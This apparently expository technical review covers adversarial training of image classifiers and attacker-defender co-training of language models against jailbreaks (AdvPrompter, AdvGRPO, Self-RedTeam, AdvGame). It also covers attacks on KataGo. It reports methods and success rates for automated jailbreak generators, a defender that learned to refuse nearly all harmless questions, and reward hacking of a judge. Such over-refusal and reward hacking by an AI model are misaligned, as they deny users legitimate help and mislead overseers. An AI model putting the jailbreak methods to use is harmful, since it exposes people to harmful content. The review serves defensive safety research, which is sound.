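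Under the improved settings, the gains over PGD training in accuracy against 100-step PGD shrank to 0.81 points for the per-image version and to 0.38 and 0.23 for the generators. Early stopping may not be the main cause of this drop, because training in the first experiment already ended one epoch after the learning rate was cut, about when Rice and colleagues would have stopped it. The improved settings also changed the weight penalty and the larger network. Dong and colleagues report one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs, so a gain of 0.23 points could easily be chance.

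They did not run AutoAttack. Their six attacks left the classifier that Mądry and colleagues released with 44.89% accuracy, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for the same method, so AutoAttack might lower the other figures by a point or so too. If it lowered the accuracy of the ADT classifiers more than that of the PGD-trained one, much of the gain would disappear. An attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs alone preserved the ranking, with 54.37% for PGD training and between 55.67% and 56.27% for the three versions of ADT, which makes misleading gradients a less likely explanation for the gain. More recent comparisons, such as *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), use AutoAttack alongside a version of PGD adapted to randomised defences.

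### Variety or tightness

The expected loss over a distribution cannot exceed the loss at its worst perturbation, and the entropy term lowers it further. Even a perfectly solved ADT attack would therefore give a looser lower bound on R(θ) than a perfectly solved ordinary attack. If training against it gives a more robust classifier, the advantage presumably comes from something other than a tighter bound. This argument is not conclusive, because real attacks are imperfect. With 200 gradients per image, the per-image attack was slightly stronger than 20-step PGD on defended classifiers, but Dong and colleagues do not report the loss that each attacker caused during training.

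Their experiments separate the effect of using a distribution from that of using a generator if we include the generator they trained without noise when they tried to reproduce Jiang and colleagues' method. The four classifiers below have the same architecture, and the figures are their accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| | One perturbation per image | Distribution of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each image | 49.40% | 51.69% |
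| Generator shared by all images | 47.14% | 51.26% |

Replacing a single perturbation with a distribution raised accuracy by 2.29 points with search and by 4.12 points with a generator. Replacing search with a generator lowered accuracy by 2.26 points for a single perturbation and by 0.43 points for a distribution. On these figures, the accuracy gain comes from the distribution, and the generator reduces the computation needed to train on one.

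The generator without noise trained a classifier four points less robust than the generator with noise did, and a lower attainable loss cannot explain the gap. If any generator's noise input is fixed at the value that does the most damage on average, the result is a generator without noise whose loss is at least as high as the original's expected loss.

Other measurements support this. Against an undefended classifier, perturbations drawn from the per-image distributions were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for those from restarted PGD. Raising λ from zero generally increased both the entropy and the finished classifier's robustness, but too large a value reduced robustness. Training on several damaging perturbations can lower the loss under all of them when training on any single one would not, as in the example with perturbations a and b.

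Dong and colleagues also combined ADT with TRADES, a training objective that adds a penalty for how far the prediction moves under perturbation to the loss on the unaltered image. With a small weight on that penalty, accuracy under all six attacks was 47.75% for TRADES alone, 49.05% with the per-image distributions and 50.78% with the distribution generator. The generator produced the more robust classifier here, even though it only approximates the per-image search. With a larger weight, the per-image version was 0.12 points more accurate.

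Variety may still not fully explain the gain. Dong and colleagues attribute it to smoother loss surfaces, and averaging the loss over a spread of perturbations would smooth the surface even if the perturbations were not especially damaging. Their paper does not compare ADT with PGD plus random noise of a similar spread.

### How much the strength of the inner attack matters

In some experiments, a better inner search produced a more robust classifier. Xiong and Hsieh trained one MNIST classifier with PGD and another with PGD plus a line search that chose the size of each step, changing nothing else. Training with the line search raised accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% against ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% against PGD with the line search. Huang and colleagues also found that in one-step training on CIFAR-10, larger steps, up to a point, brought the loss closer to that of ten-step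 PGD and raised the classifier's robust accuracy.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue for weaker attacks instead. Their friendly adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that the classifier clearly mislabels:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \min_k L(f_\theta(x+\delta), k) \ge \rho$$

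The constraint requires some wrong class k to fit the perturbed image better than the correct label y by at least ρ. In practice, PGD runs until the predicted label changes, then for up to τ further steps. If the label never changes, PGD runs to its usual limit. A more robust classifier takes more steps to fool, so the attack adjusts automatically.

Part of the reasoning is that an image counts as an error in robust accuracy once its predicted label changes, however much higher the loss could go. Further steps raise the inner loss but can push the image deep into another class's region. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal features for different classes then became badly mixed, and fitting such images lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. In their experiments with two networks, robust accuracy rose as τ increased from zero but levelled off beyond about two extra steps, while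 accuracy on unaltered images kept falling.

In their comparison on a large CIFAR-10 network, friendly adversarial training reaches 89.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.13% under 20-step PGD, against 87.30% and 45.80% for PGD training. The baseline is again the early figure from Mądry and colleagues, which later PGD training has far surpassed. The result is less favourable under AutoAttack. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) lists 43.05% for friendly adversarial training and 46.26% for PGD training, on networks of the same design. It reproduced the PGD result but copied the other from an earlier paper, so the training conditions may differ. The milder attack appears to trade about three points of robustness for three points of ordinary accuracy. This is evidence of diminishing returns from a stronger attack,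 but it falls well short of showing that weaker attacks make classifiers more robust.

### Collapse under a one-step attack

One-step training breaks the link between attack strength and robustness most sharply. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with FGSM from different starting points and with different step sizes, then tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The table's second column, calculated here from their settings, gives the typical length of the training perturbation as a share of the longest allowed, assuming that the gradient's sign does not depend on the starting point.

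| Start and step size | Length of perturbation | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, 8/255 | 100% | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random, 8/255 | 82% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random, 10/255 | 89% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random, 16/255 | 100% | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A somewhat longer perturbation gave a more robust classifier, but full-length perturbations gave no robustness. Training took about 12 minutes in each case, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD, which reached 50.69% with the same techniques for fast training.

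Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that without it the classifier overfits to a restricted set of perturbations, which would suggest that the random start helps by adding variety. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this explanation. It tested the idea with a modified version of ten-step PGD training, which reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the standard version. It argues that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. The lengths in the table fit this account. Variety therefore seems to matter less in one-step training than in ADT, though the varied perturbations replace something different in each case.

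The random start does not remove the problem either. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) dropped the random start and ran PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The classifier collapsed and recovered several times, and ended up robust. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews later remedies, including learned starting points, and concludes that the mechanism is still not adequately explained.

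This is the best theoretical argument for an attacker that adapts. After a collapse, FGSM keeps overshooting the points where the loss is highest because its step size is fixed. A generator trained on the loss could learn to output smaller perturbations, so that the classifier would again train on strong attacks. But it would have to do so before the classifier had lost much of its robustness. The learned-start generator also prevented a collapse only when it received the gradient.

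In the collapse, the gap between the training attack and the worst case grows. The attack was reasonably strong against the classifier at the start, but training then changed the weights so that the same attack was nearly useless. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that when no collapse occurs, the attack's success rate is directly related to the classifier's robustness.

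### Robust overfitting

A classifier can also lose robustness while the attack on its training images remains strong. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and measured its error under ten-step PGD on test images. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, which is separate from the collapse of one-step training. The table shows how widely it occurs.

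| Dataset and budget | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

A generator that found a higher loss on the training images would not necessarily help here, because the failure is in generalizing from training images to test images. The bound on R(θ_A), with R measured on the training set, likewise guarantees nothing about new images.

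Robust overfitting also makes it easy to mistake a better stopping time for a better attack. TRADES, with a robust error of 43.4%, was thought to improve substantially on PGD training, but PGD training with early stopping reached 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES and ran the training to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. The eight points lost between the best and final checkpoints are several times larger than any gain ADT achieved. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which slightly understates the error. A fair comparison would choose every method's checkpoint by the same rule, on separate validation images.

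Of the other remedies they tried, only additional unlabelled data improved on early stopping, and its results varied widely from epoch to epoch. The later record on RobustBench fits this finding, since Bartoldson and colleagues set it with far more training data, a large network and a conventional ten-step gradient attack. Their classifier scored close to 20 points higher than the best ones in Dong and colleagues' experiments, although the two groups tested with different attacks. No change of inner attack discussed so far has produced nearly as large a gain over a well-trained baseline.

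### A decisive test

To settle the question, an experiment can compare the four training methods from the table of searches and generators: PGD, a distribution optimised per image, a generator without noise, and a distribution generator. For a fair comparison, it must give each method the same compute, measure attack strength the same way for all four, and measure the result exactly.

A comparison at equal compute should count the generator's forward and backward passes and its updates, as well as passes through the classifier. Seven-step PGD training takes eight passes per image. A generator that halves the training time should therefore be compared with PGD using about three steps, or use the time saved for extra updates. Every method should get the same tuning effort and the same stopping rule.

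At regular intervals, the experimenters would freeze the classifier in each run and measure the loss that every attacker causes at those weights, on training and held-out images. A run that trains on PGD examples has no generator, so they would have to train one alongside the classifier without using its perturbations to update the classifier. A long search with many restarts would serve as a reference. Comparing the losses would show whether an adapting generator finds a higher loss than PGD with equal compute, and when during training it falls behind. Recording the weight gradient from each attack, and its angle to the gradient from the reference search, would test whether a higher loss comes with a better update.

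For a small network, the worst case can be computed exactly. Rice and colleagues list mixed-integer linear programs among the methods that can certify robustness exactly, though they do not always scale to large networks. Most such networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and otherwise output zero. The program represents each neuron's state by a variable that is either 0 or 1. Once all the states are fixed, the network is linear, and the solver can search the combinations for a perturbation that gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If it proves that none exists, the image is certified. The same calculation gives the largest lead that any wrong class can reach. If that lead replaced the usual loss as the measure of damage, the gap between each attacker and the worst case would be known exactly at the finished weights.

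If the generator caused more damage than PGD at the same weights and its classifiers had higher verified accuracy, that would support the argument from tightness. If verified accuracy were higher even though the attack was weaker, variety or smoothing would be a more likely explanation, and the versions without noise would help to tell whether the distribution was responsible. If the attack were stronger but verified accuracy did not improve, the argument would fail at some step after its first premise, and the recorded gradients would help to show which one.

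The test would need about 17 runs of each method to detect a gain of 0.38 points with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, close to the spread that Zhang and colleagues report under 20-step PGD. That many runs is feasible for a small MNIST network. The test's result might differ for larger networks and natural photographs, where the best perturbation is harder for a generator to predict and exact verification is infeasible.

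## Training attacker and defender language models together

The experiments on images rely on a cap on how much each pixel can change, a known correct label, and a gradient from the loss back to the attacker. Attacks on language models usually have none of these. An attacker starts with a request that the model should refuse, and rewords or extends it until the model complies. Researchers call the resulting prompt a jailbreak.

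### What changes with text

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gradients can help identify which token to replace, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes, and any token swap is a large change. Gradients also can't pass from the target model back to a prompt generator's weights in the usual way, because the generator has to choose discrete tokens before the target can process them.

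There is also no ε to mark the allowed set. The prompt should still ask for the same thing, since a model that answers a different and harmless question has not failed. Some researchers also require natural-sounding text, because a filter can easily catch gibberish. Neither condition has an agreed boundary, so another language model often decides whether a prompt qualifies. A language model usually also judges whether the reply is harmful. If J(x, r) is the judge's score for reply r to request x, the generator g_φ, now itself a language model, has the objective

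$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim g_\phi(\cdot|x),\; r \sim f_\theta(\cdot|q)} \left[ J(x, r) \right]$$

where q is the prompt it writes and f_θ is the defender. Reinforcement learning can raise this score without a gradient through the tokens, by making high-scoring prompts more probable, as REINFORCE does for the PGD settings in LAS-AT.

The defender could avoid giving harmful replies by refusing everything, so training also has to reward it for answering harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An earlier defence, LLM-LAT, stopped nearly all harmful replies from one Llama model. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

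### AdvPrompter

Searching for a single prompt is slow. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, timed two established methods at 20 to 23 minutes per prompt. Their own generator, AdvPrompter, is a language model that writes a suffix for a given request in one or two seconds. Its training repeats three steps:

1. For each request, a search builds a suffix token by token. The generator proposes candidates, and the search favours those that make a compliant reply more probable while keeping the text readable.
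2. The resulting suffixes go into a store that gives priority to successful ones.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the generator to make the stored suffixes more probable, which improves its proposals for the next search.

The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. Fine-tuning on known solutions risks the averaging that Amos, a co-author of AdvPrompter, warns about. AdvPrompter largely avoids this because it outputs a probability distribution over suffixes and its search favours suffixes to which the generator already assigns high probability.

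Training AdvPrompter took about 16 hours for targets with seven billion weights. On similar hardware, 42 to 47 separate searches would take as long, so it makes up its training time after far fewer attacks than the image generators, which needed thousands of images. AdvPrompter succeeds less often per attempt than AutoDAN, a search for readable suffixes. On the training requests, AutoDAN broke the open model Vicuna-7b 92.7% of the time. AdvPrompter's first suffix succeeded on 56.7%, and at least one of ten did on 93.3%. On new requests, its first suffix succeeded on only 33.4%, a large generalisation error.

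Against Llama2-7b, AdvPrompter succeeded on the first try for 8.0% of training requests, compared with 20.9% for AutoDAN. Fine-tuning AdvPrompter's generator beforehand on suffixes found against another model raised its rate to 23.4%. The generator's design had not changed, so incomplete training must have caused much of the original shortfall, and the amortisation gap cannot have been the main cause.

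Paulus and colleagues then had AdvPrompter write 2,000 prompts against each of two models, and fine-tuned the models to refuse them. On held-out requests, AdvPrompter's first-try success against Vicuna-7b fell from 43.3% to 0.9%. But when they resumed training the generator against the retrained models, its success rate reached roughly a third of its level against the originals. The experiment ended after this one cycle. Retraining barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

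### Rewards and alternation in AdvGRPO

Co-training repeats this cycle many times with much shorter turns. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train two separate models with a method they call AdvGRPO. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each request and compares each output's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

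$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes outputs with a positive Â more probable and those with a negative Â less probable. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges the outputs with marks from 0 to 10. It marks a reply to a harmful request for how well it serves the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). It marks the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the request (f), adherence to an assigned strategy (s) and coherence (h). These marks combine into an attack reward 𝒜 and a prompt reward 𝒫:

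$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a(c+d)}{200}, \qquad \mathcal{P} = \frac{f(s+h)}{200}$$

The attacker trains on both 𝒜 and 𝒫, with half as much weight on 𝒫. Early in training, when most attacks fail, 𝒫 can still separate better prompts from worse ones. The defender's reward is 1 − 𝒜 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, which make up half of its training, the reward is ad/100, so the defender has to give relevant and detailed answers. AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately before combining them, so a reward that varies little still affects training.

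As a side effect of the formula for 𝒜, the defender earns 0.5 for a thorough, safe answer but 1 for a plain refusal. This happens when the judge gives the safe answer full marks for serving the request and for detail but none for harm, which makes 𝒜 0.5.

The attacker first trains against a frozen model. The attacker and defender then take turns, starting with the attacker, each training for ten steps while the other is frozen, for up to 500 steps in all. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without the attacker's initial training, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Wang and Yu had the same problem with images.

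Removing the head start raised the defender's average failure rate from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, combined here with ready-made jailbreaks. On a second collection, WildJailbreak, the rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. Switching between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten changed these rates by about one percentage point. Each average covers three runs, and the standard deviation on WildJailbreak reached 16.9 points without the head start, so even the larger differences could be due to chance.

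The preliminary training produced strong attackers. With a single message, a Qwen2.5 attacker with 14 billion weights broke GPT-4.1 on 79.5% of HarmBench requests, up from 33.0% before training. In conversations of up to five messages, it succeeded on 91.0%. Models that had only had their safety training removed reached at most 55.0%, so removing refusals is not enough to make an attacker this strong. These rates are for attackers trained against a frozen target, before any co-training.

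### One model in both roles, or two

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, the defender replies, and a judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns rewards when its reply is harmless, when it refuses a harmful prompt, and when it answers a harmless one. The attacker receives the opposite of these rewards, plus a bonus if its rewriting doesn't change whether the request is harmful. Each role also writes reasoning that the other doesn't see.

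Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the judge never scores the defender's reply as unsafe. In that version, a refusal scores zero and an unsafe reply scores below zero. The defender can secure zero by always refusing, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. But a model that refuses everything also meets this guarantee, and they do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

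In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give the attacker and defender separate weights and rewards that are not exact opposites. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. An attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's can also succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The judge picks the better of two replies, and training makes that reply more probable relative to the other.

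AdvGame updates the attacker and defender at every step, but generates the training text with running averages of their recent weights. When the current weights generated it instead, the defender's failure rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. Some lag behind the latest opponent may help, perhaps because averaging smooths out short-lived swings. The experiment removed both averages at once, so it does not show which one mattered.

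All three methods have been used to train the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives each paper's own measurements before and after training. DAN is a set of jailbreaks in the "Do Anything Now" style, and WildGuardTest is another set of harmful prompts. The first four result columns show how often the defender produced harmful replies, and the last shows how often it answered XSTest's harmless questions.

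| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 30.3% → 17.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 23.7% → 2.0% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

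The papers report different starting figures for the same model because they scored replies differently. Its failure rate on HarmBench before training ranges from 18.8% to 31.6%, a wider gap than the one between AdvGame's and AdvGRPO's final results. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless copy the other two methods' scores from the AdvGame paper and conclude that their own defenders answer more of XSTest. Relative to each paper's own starting point, AdvGame's XSTest score fell by 1.2 points and AdvGRPO's by between 0 and 2.0, so the apparent advantage disappears.

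In AdvGRPO, the defender trained against the larger attacker was safer than the one trained against the smaller attacker, but it answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (88.8% compared with 95.6%). Each result comes from a single run.

### Does the attacker need to adapt?

Two of the papers compare co-training with an attack that does not improve. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks, with the same extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations that they used in self-play. For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that learned only to produce prompts in the right format. The table gives the rates of harmful replies.

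| Test | Liu: original | Liu: fixed attacks | Liu: self-play | AdvGame: original | AdvGame: fixed attacker | AdvGame: adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Training against the adapting attacker produced a safer defender in five of the six comparisons, by a substantial margin on WildJailbreak. But in the AdvGame experiment, the fixed attacker alone achieved 82% to 99% of the total reduction. That attacker still wrote new prompts throughout training, so the defender saw more variety than a fixed list would provide. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, self-play produced 50% more training samples, though the two methods took about the same total time once both included the additional fine-tuning. The self-play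 model also refused slightly more often, answering 96.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts compared with 98.8% for the other model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments include no fixed-attack comparison, so AdvGRPO's results do not show how much its adapting attacker contributed.

Training on fixed attacks worked much better here than in Wang and Yu's image experiments, where it gave little or no protection from PGD. This is partly because the tests differ. PGD searches for weaknesses in the finished classifier, while the benchmarks in the table use prompts written in advance, many of them for other models. These prompts are closer to adversarial images transferred from another model than to a white-box attack.

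Both papers also report results for attacks that were not used in training and that adapt to the finished defender. On the Qwen defender, AdvGame lowered the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG, which uses gradients to find suffixes that need not be readable, still succeeded on 25.3% of requests, down from 61.6%. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% within ten tries, less than half GCG's rate, so testing the defender only against its training opponent would understate its weakness. Paulus and colleagues designed the defence for natural language, so its training did not cover suffixes like GCG's.

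Liu and colleagues' defenders were weak against long conversations. After self-play training, the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, fell only from 88% to 80% against their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. These tests compare the self-play model with the original, not with a defender trained on fixed attacks, so they show that training helped against independent attackers but not that the training attacker's adaptation was the reason.

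### Collapse onto a few attack styles

A generator that has found one reliable style of attack gets no additional reward for using another. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, one tactic eventually made up 86.3% of its prompts. With both models training through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because the defender learned to resist whichever one became common.

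Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO tends to narrow the attacker's range in co-training too, and suspect that this left their defender weaker on DAN. The way GRPO normalizes rewards may add to the problem. Suppose half the prompts in a group use a style that earns 1.0 and the other half use one that earns 0.9. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so Â is 1 for the first style and −1 for the second. Both values would be the same if the second style had earned 0, so GRPO pushes a slightly worse style down as hard as a useless one.

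They tested two remedies that act on the randomness of individual tokens. The first adds a reward for entropy when the attacker's word choices become too predictable, and the second rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy. After 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, they compared eight attacks per request:

| | No remedy | Entropy reward | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
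| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward made the wording more varied, but the attacker still placed its requests in similar fictional or professional settings. A somewhat larger reward made its text incoherent. Dong and colleagues also used entropy to spread out their image perturbations, with better results for the defender. Changing the random pixel values changes the perturbation, but thousands of different wordings may express the same strategy.

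Other remedies change the attacker's training objective. One is a diversity reward, which gives the attacker a higher score for prompts that differ in meaning or strategy from earlier ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding one to AdvGRPO, and note that Beutel and colleagues (2024) obtained effective and varied attacks with a similar reward. The reward must also depend on whether the attack succeeds, or the attacker can earn it with unusual prompts that don't work.

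The attacker could also learn to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, it would use the two styles 53% and 47% of the time, while an attacker that only maximises reward would always use the first. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which AdvGame applies with strength β = 0.1, has an intermediate effect. If g₀ is the original model and R the reward, the best attacker under this penalty is

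$$g^*(q|x) \propto g_0(q|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(q)}{\beta}\right)$$

If both styles start out equally likely and the rewards are on the same scale as in this example, the split at β = 0.1 is 73% to 27%. Neither rule guarantees a variety of strategies, because both assign probability to individual prompts. If one style has a hundred effective wordings and another has ten, proportional sampling will use the first about ten times as often.

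It is unclear how much variety in the attacker's prompts helps the defender. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, removing the private reasoning made the self-play attacker's prompts the least varied of all. Yet the 14-billion-weight Qwen defender trained this way, without the additional fine-tuning, failed on fewer HarmBench prompts than the one trained with private reasoning (3.1% against 4.6%). It failed on more prompts from WildJailbreak (30.8% against 27.2%) and DAN (8.2% against 4.0%). On Llama models, removing the reasoning led to severe over-refusal. Because private reasoning also changes how the defender answers, these results cannot isolate the effect of variety.

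### When the judge is wrong

The judge's verdicts determine the rewards of both the attacker and the defender, so its errors affect what both learn. If the judge misses a type of harmful reply, the defender has no incentive to stop giving it, and the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it. Training can then settle without fixing the weakness, and neither reward will show it. If the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, the attacker learns to provoke them, and the defender learns to refuse requests it should answer.

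The judge's false alarms matter more as the defender improves and produces fewer harmful replies. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If half of all replies are harmful, about 98% of the flagged replies are actually harmful. If only 1% are harmful, that share falls to 29%, so most of the attacker's apparent successes are the judge's mistakes. Late in training, the attacker may therefore be learning to exploit the judge more than the defender.

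Scoring errors about the prompt, rather than the reply, change which prompts the attacker is allowed to use. AdvPrompter's default check only looked for phrases typical of refusals. It counted one attack as a success even though the suffix had made the request harmless, and it missed a harmful reply that began with an apology. Rescoring with a stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered AdvPrompter's success rate within ten tries on Vicuna-7b from 87.5% to 72.8%.

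The AdvGame experiments show that training rewards can be misleading. When the judge scored each reply separately instead of comparing two, both players' validation rewards looked better, but the finished defender's failure rate on HarmBench was 14.1%, compared with 4.7% under pairwise comparison. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. The two runs also used different judges to compute the validation rewards, so those rewards were not comparable. Comparing replies in pairs avoids the need for a consistent scale, but if the judge always prefers the wrong kind of reply, the models will still learn to produce it.

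AdvGRPO adds fixed rules against particular exploits. The defender earns nothing if it replies to an English request largely in a non-Latin script, a tactic that could otherwise evade the judge. The attacker's prompt reward drops to zero when the formatting of its output suggests that the attacker answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt. Such rules cover only exploits that the researchers anticipated.

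Liu and colleagues checked for overfitting to the judge by training with one judge model and scoring the result with another. Eight of eleven safety measures were better than when a single judge did both, whereas overfitting would have made them worse. They also used other judges to score their PAIR and X-Teaming tests. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but these checks would not reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

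A judge that scores only the final reply can also miss harm in earlier steps. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on language models that plan, keep memories and use tools, and found that these steps could remain unsafe even when a filter had made the final reply harmless. A reward based only on the final reply does not train the attacker to find such failures or the defender to avoid them.

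## Testing a finished defender with an attacker trained afresh

A defender that stops the attacker it was trained with may have learned to stop only the kinds of attack that attacker uses. In the two-by-two game, attack 1 always beats classifier A and attack 2 never does, so A looks perfect against an attacker stuck on attack 2. The same doubt applies to any success rate measured within a training run, such as the one *GPT-Red* (2026) reports for an attacker language model against a defender from the same run.

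### How the test works

The remedy is to freeze the defender and attack it with something it has never met:

1. Fix the defender's weights θ.
2. Train a new attacker against them, starting from weights that have had no contact with this defender. State the compute, the number of training inputs and the number of tries per input.
3. Attack held-out inputs.
4. Run a per-sample search on the same inputs, and count an input as broken if either attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does.
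5. Train an attacker in the same way against an undefended model, to check that the method works at all.

Write φ_co for the co-trained attacker's final weights, φ_new for the new attacker's, and L_search(θ) for the average loss that the search causes. Each loss is a lower bound on the worst case, so the highest of them is the best estimate:

$$\max\{L(\theta,\phi_{\text{co}}),\; L(\theta,\phi_{\text{new}}),\; L_{\text{search}}(\theta)\} \;\le\; R(\theta)$$

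If the new attacker does much better than the co-trained one, the co-trained attacker had fallen behind or got stuck. If search does much better than both, the defender has weaknesses that this kind of generator does not reach with this much training. For example, PGD lowered the accuracy of Wang and Yu's image classifier further than a newly trained generator did. If every attack fails, the defender may be robust, but the undefended control does not prove it, because a defence can make an attacker harder to train without removing the weakness.

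### Two adversaries against KataGo

The board game Go suits this test because an attacker may play any legal move and the rules determine who wins, so the test needs neither a perturbation budget nor a judge. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing groups that have no empty point beside them. Because the attacker has to respond to the victim throughout a long game, the natural choice is a trained player, called an adversarial policy.

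Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It picks moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

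The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients. It used the network's outputs to predict KataGo's replies in its own search. An untrained player almost always loses to KataGo, so training began against early versions of the network. Once the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to opponents that searched more.

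The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

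Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary from random weights against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. Without this second test, the problem would have appeared solved. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

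This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at ten million visits. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, an estimated 14% of what KataGo's training took. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing good Go.

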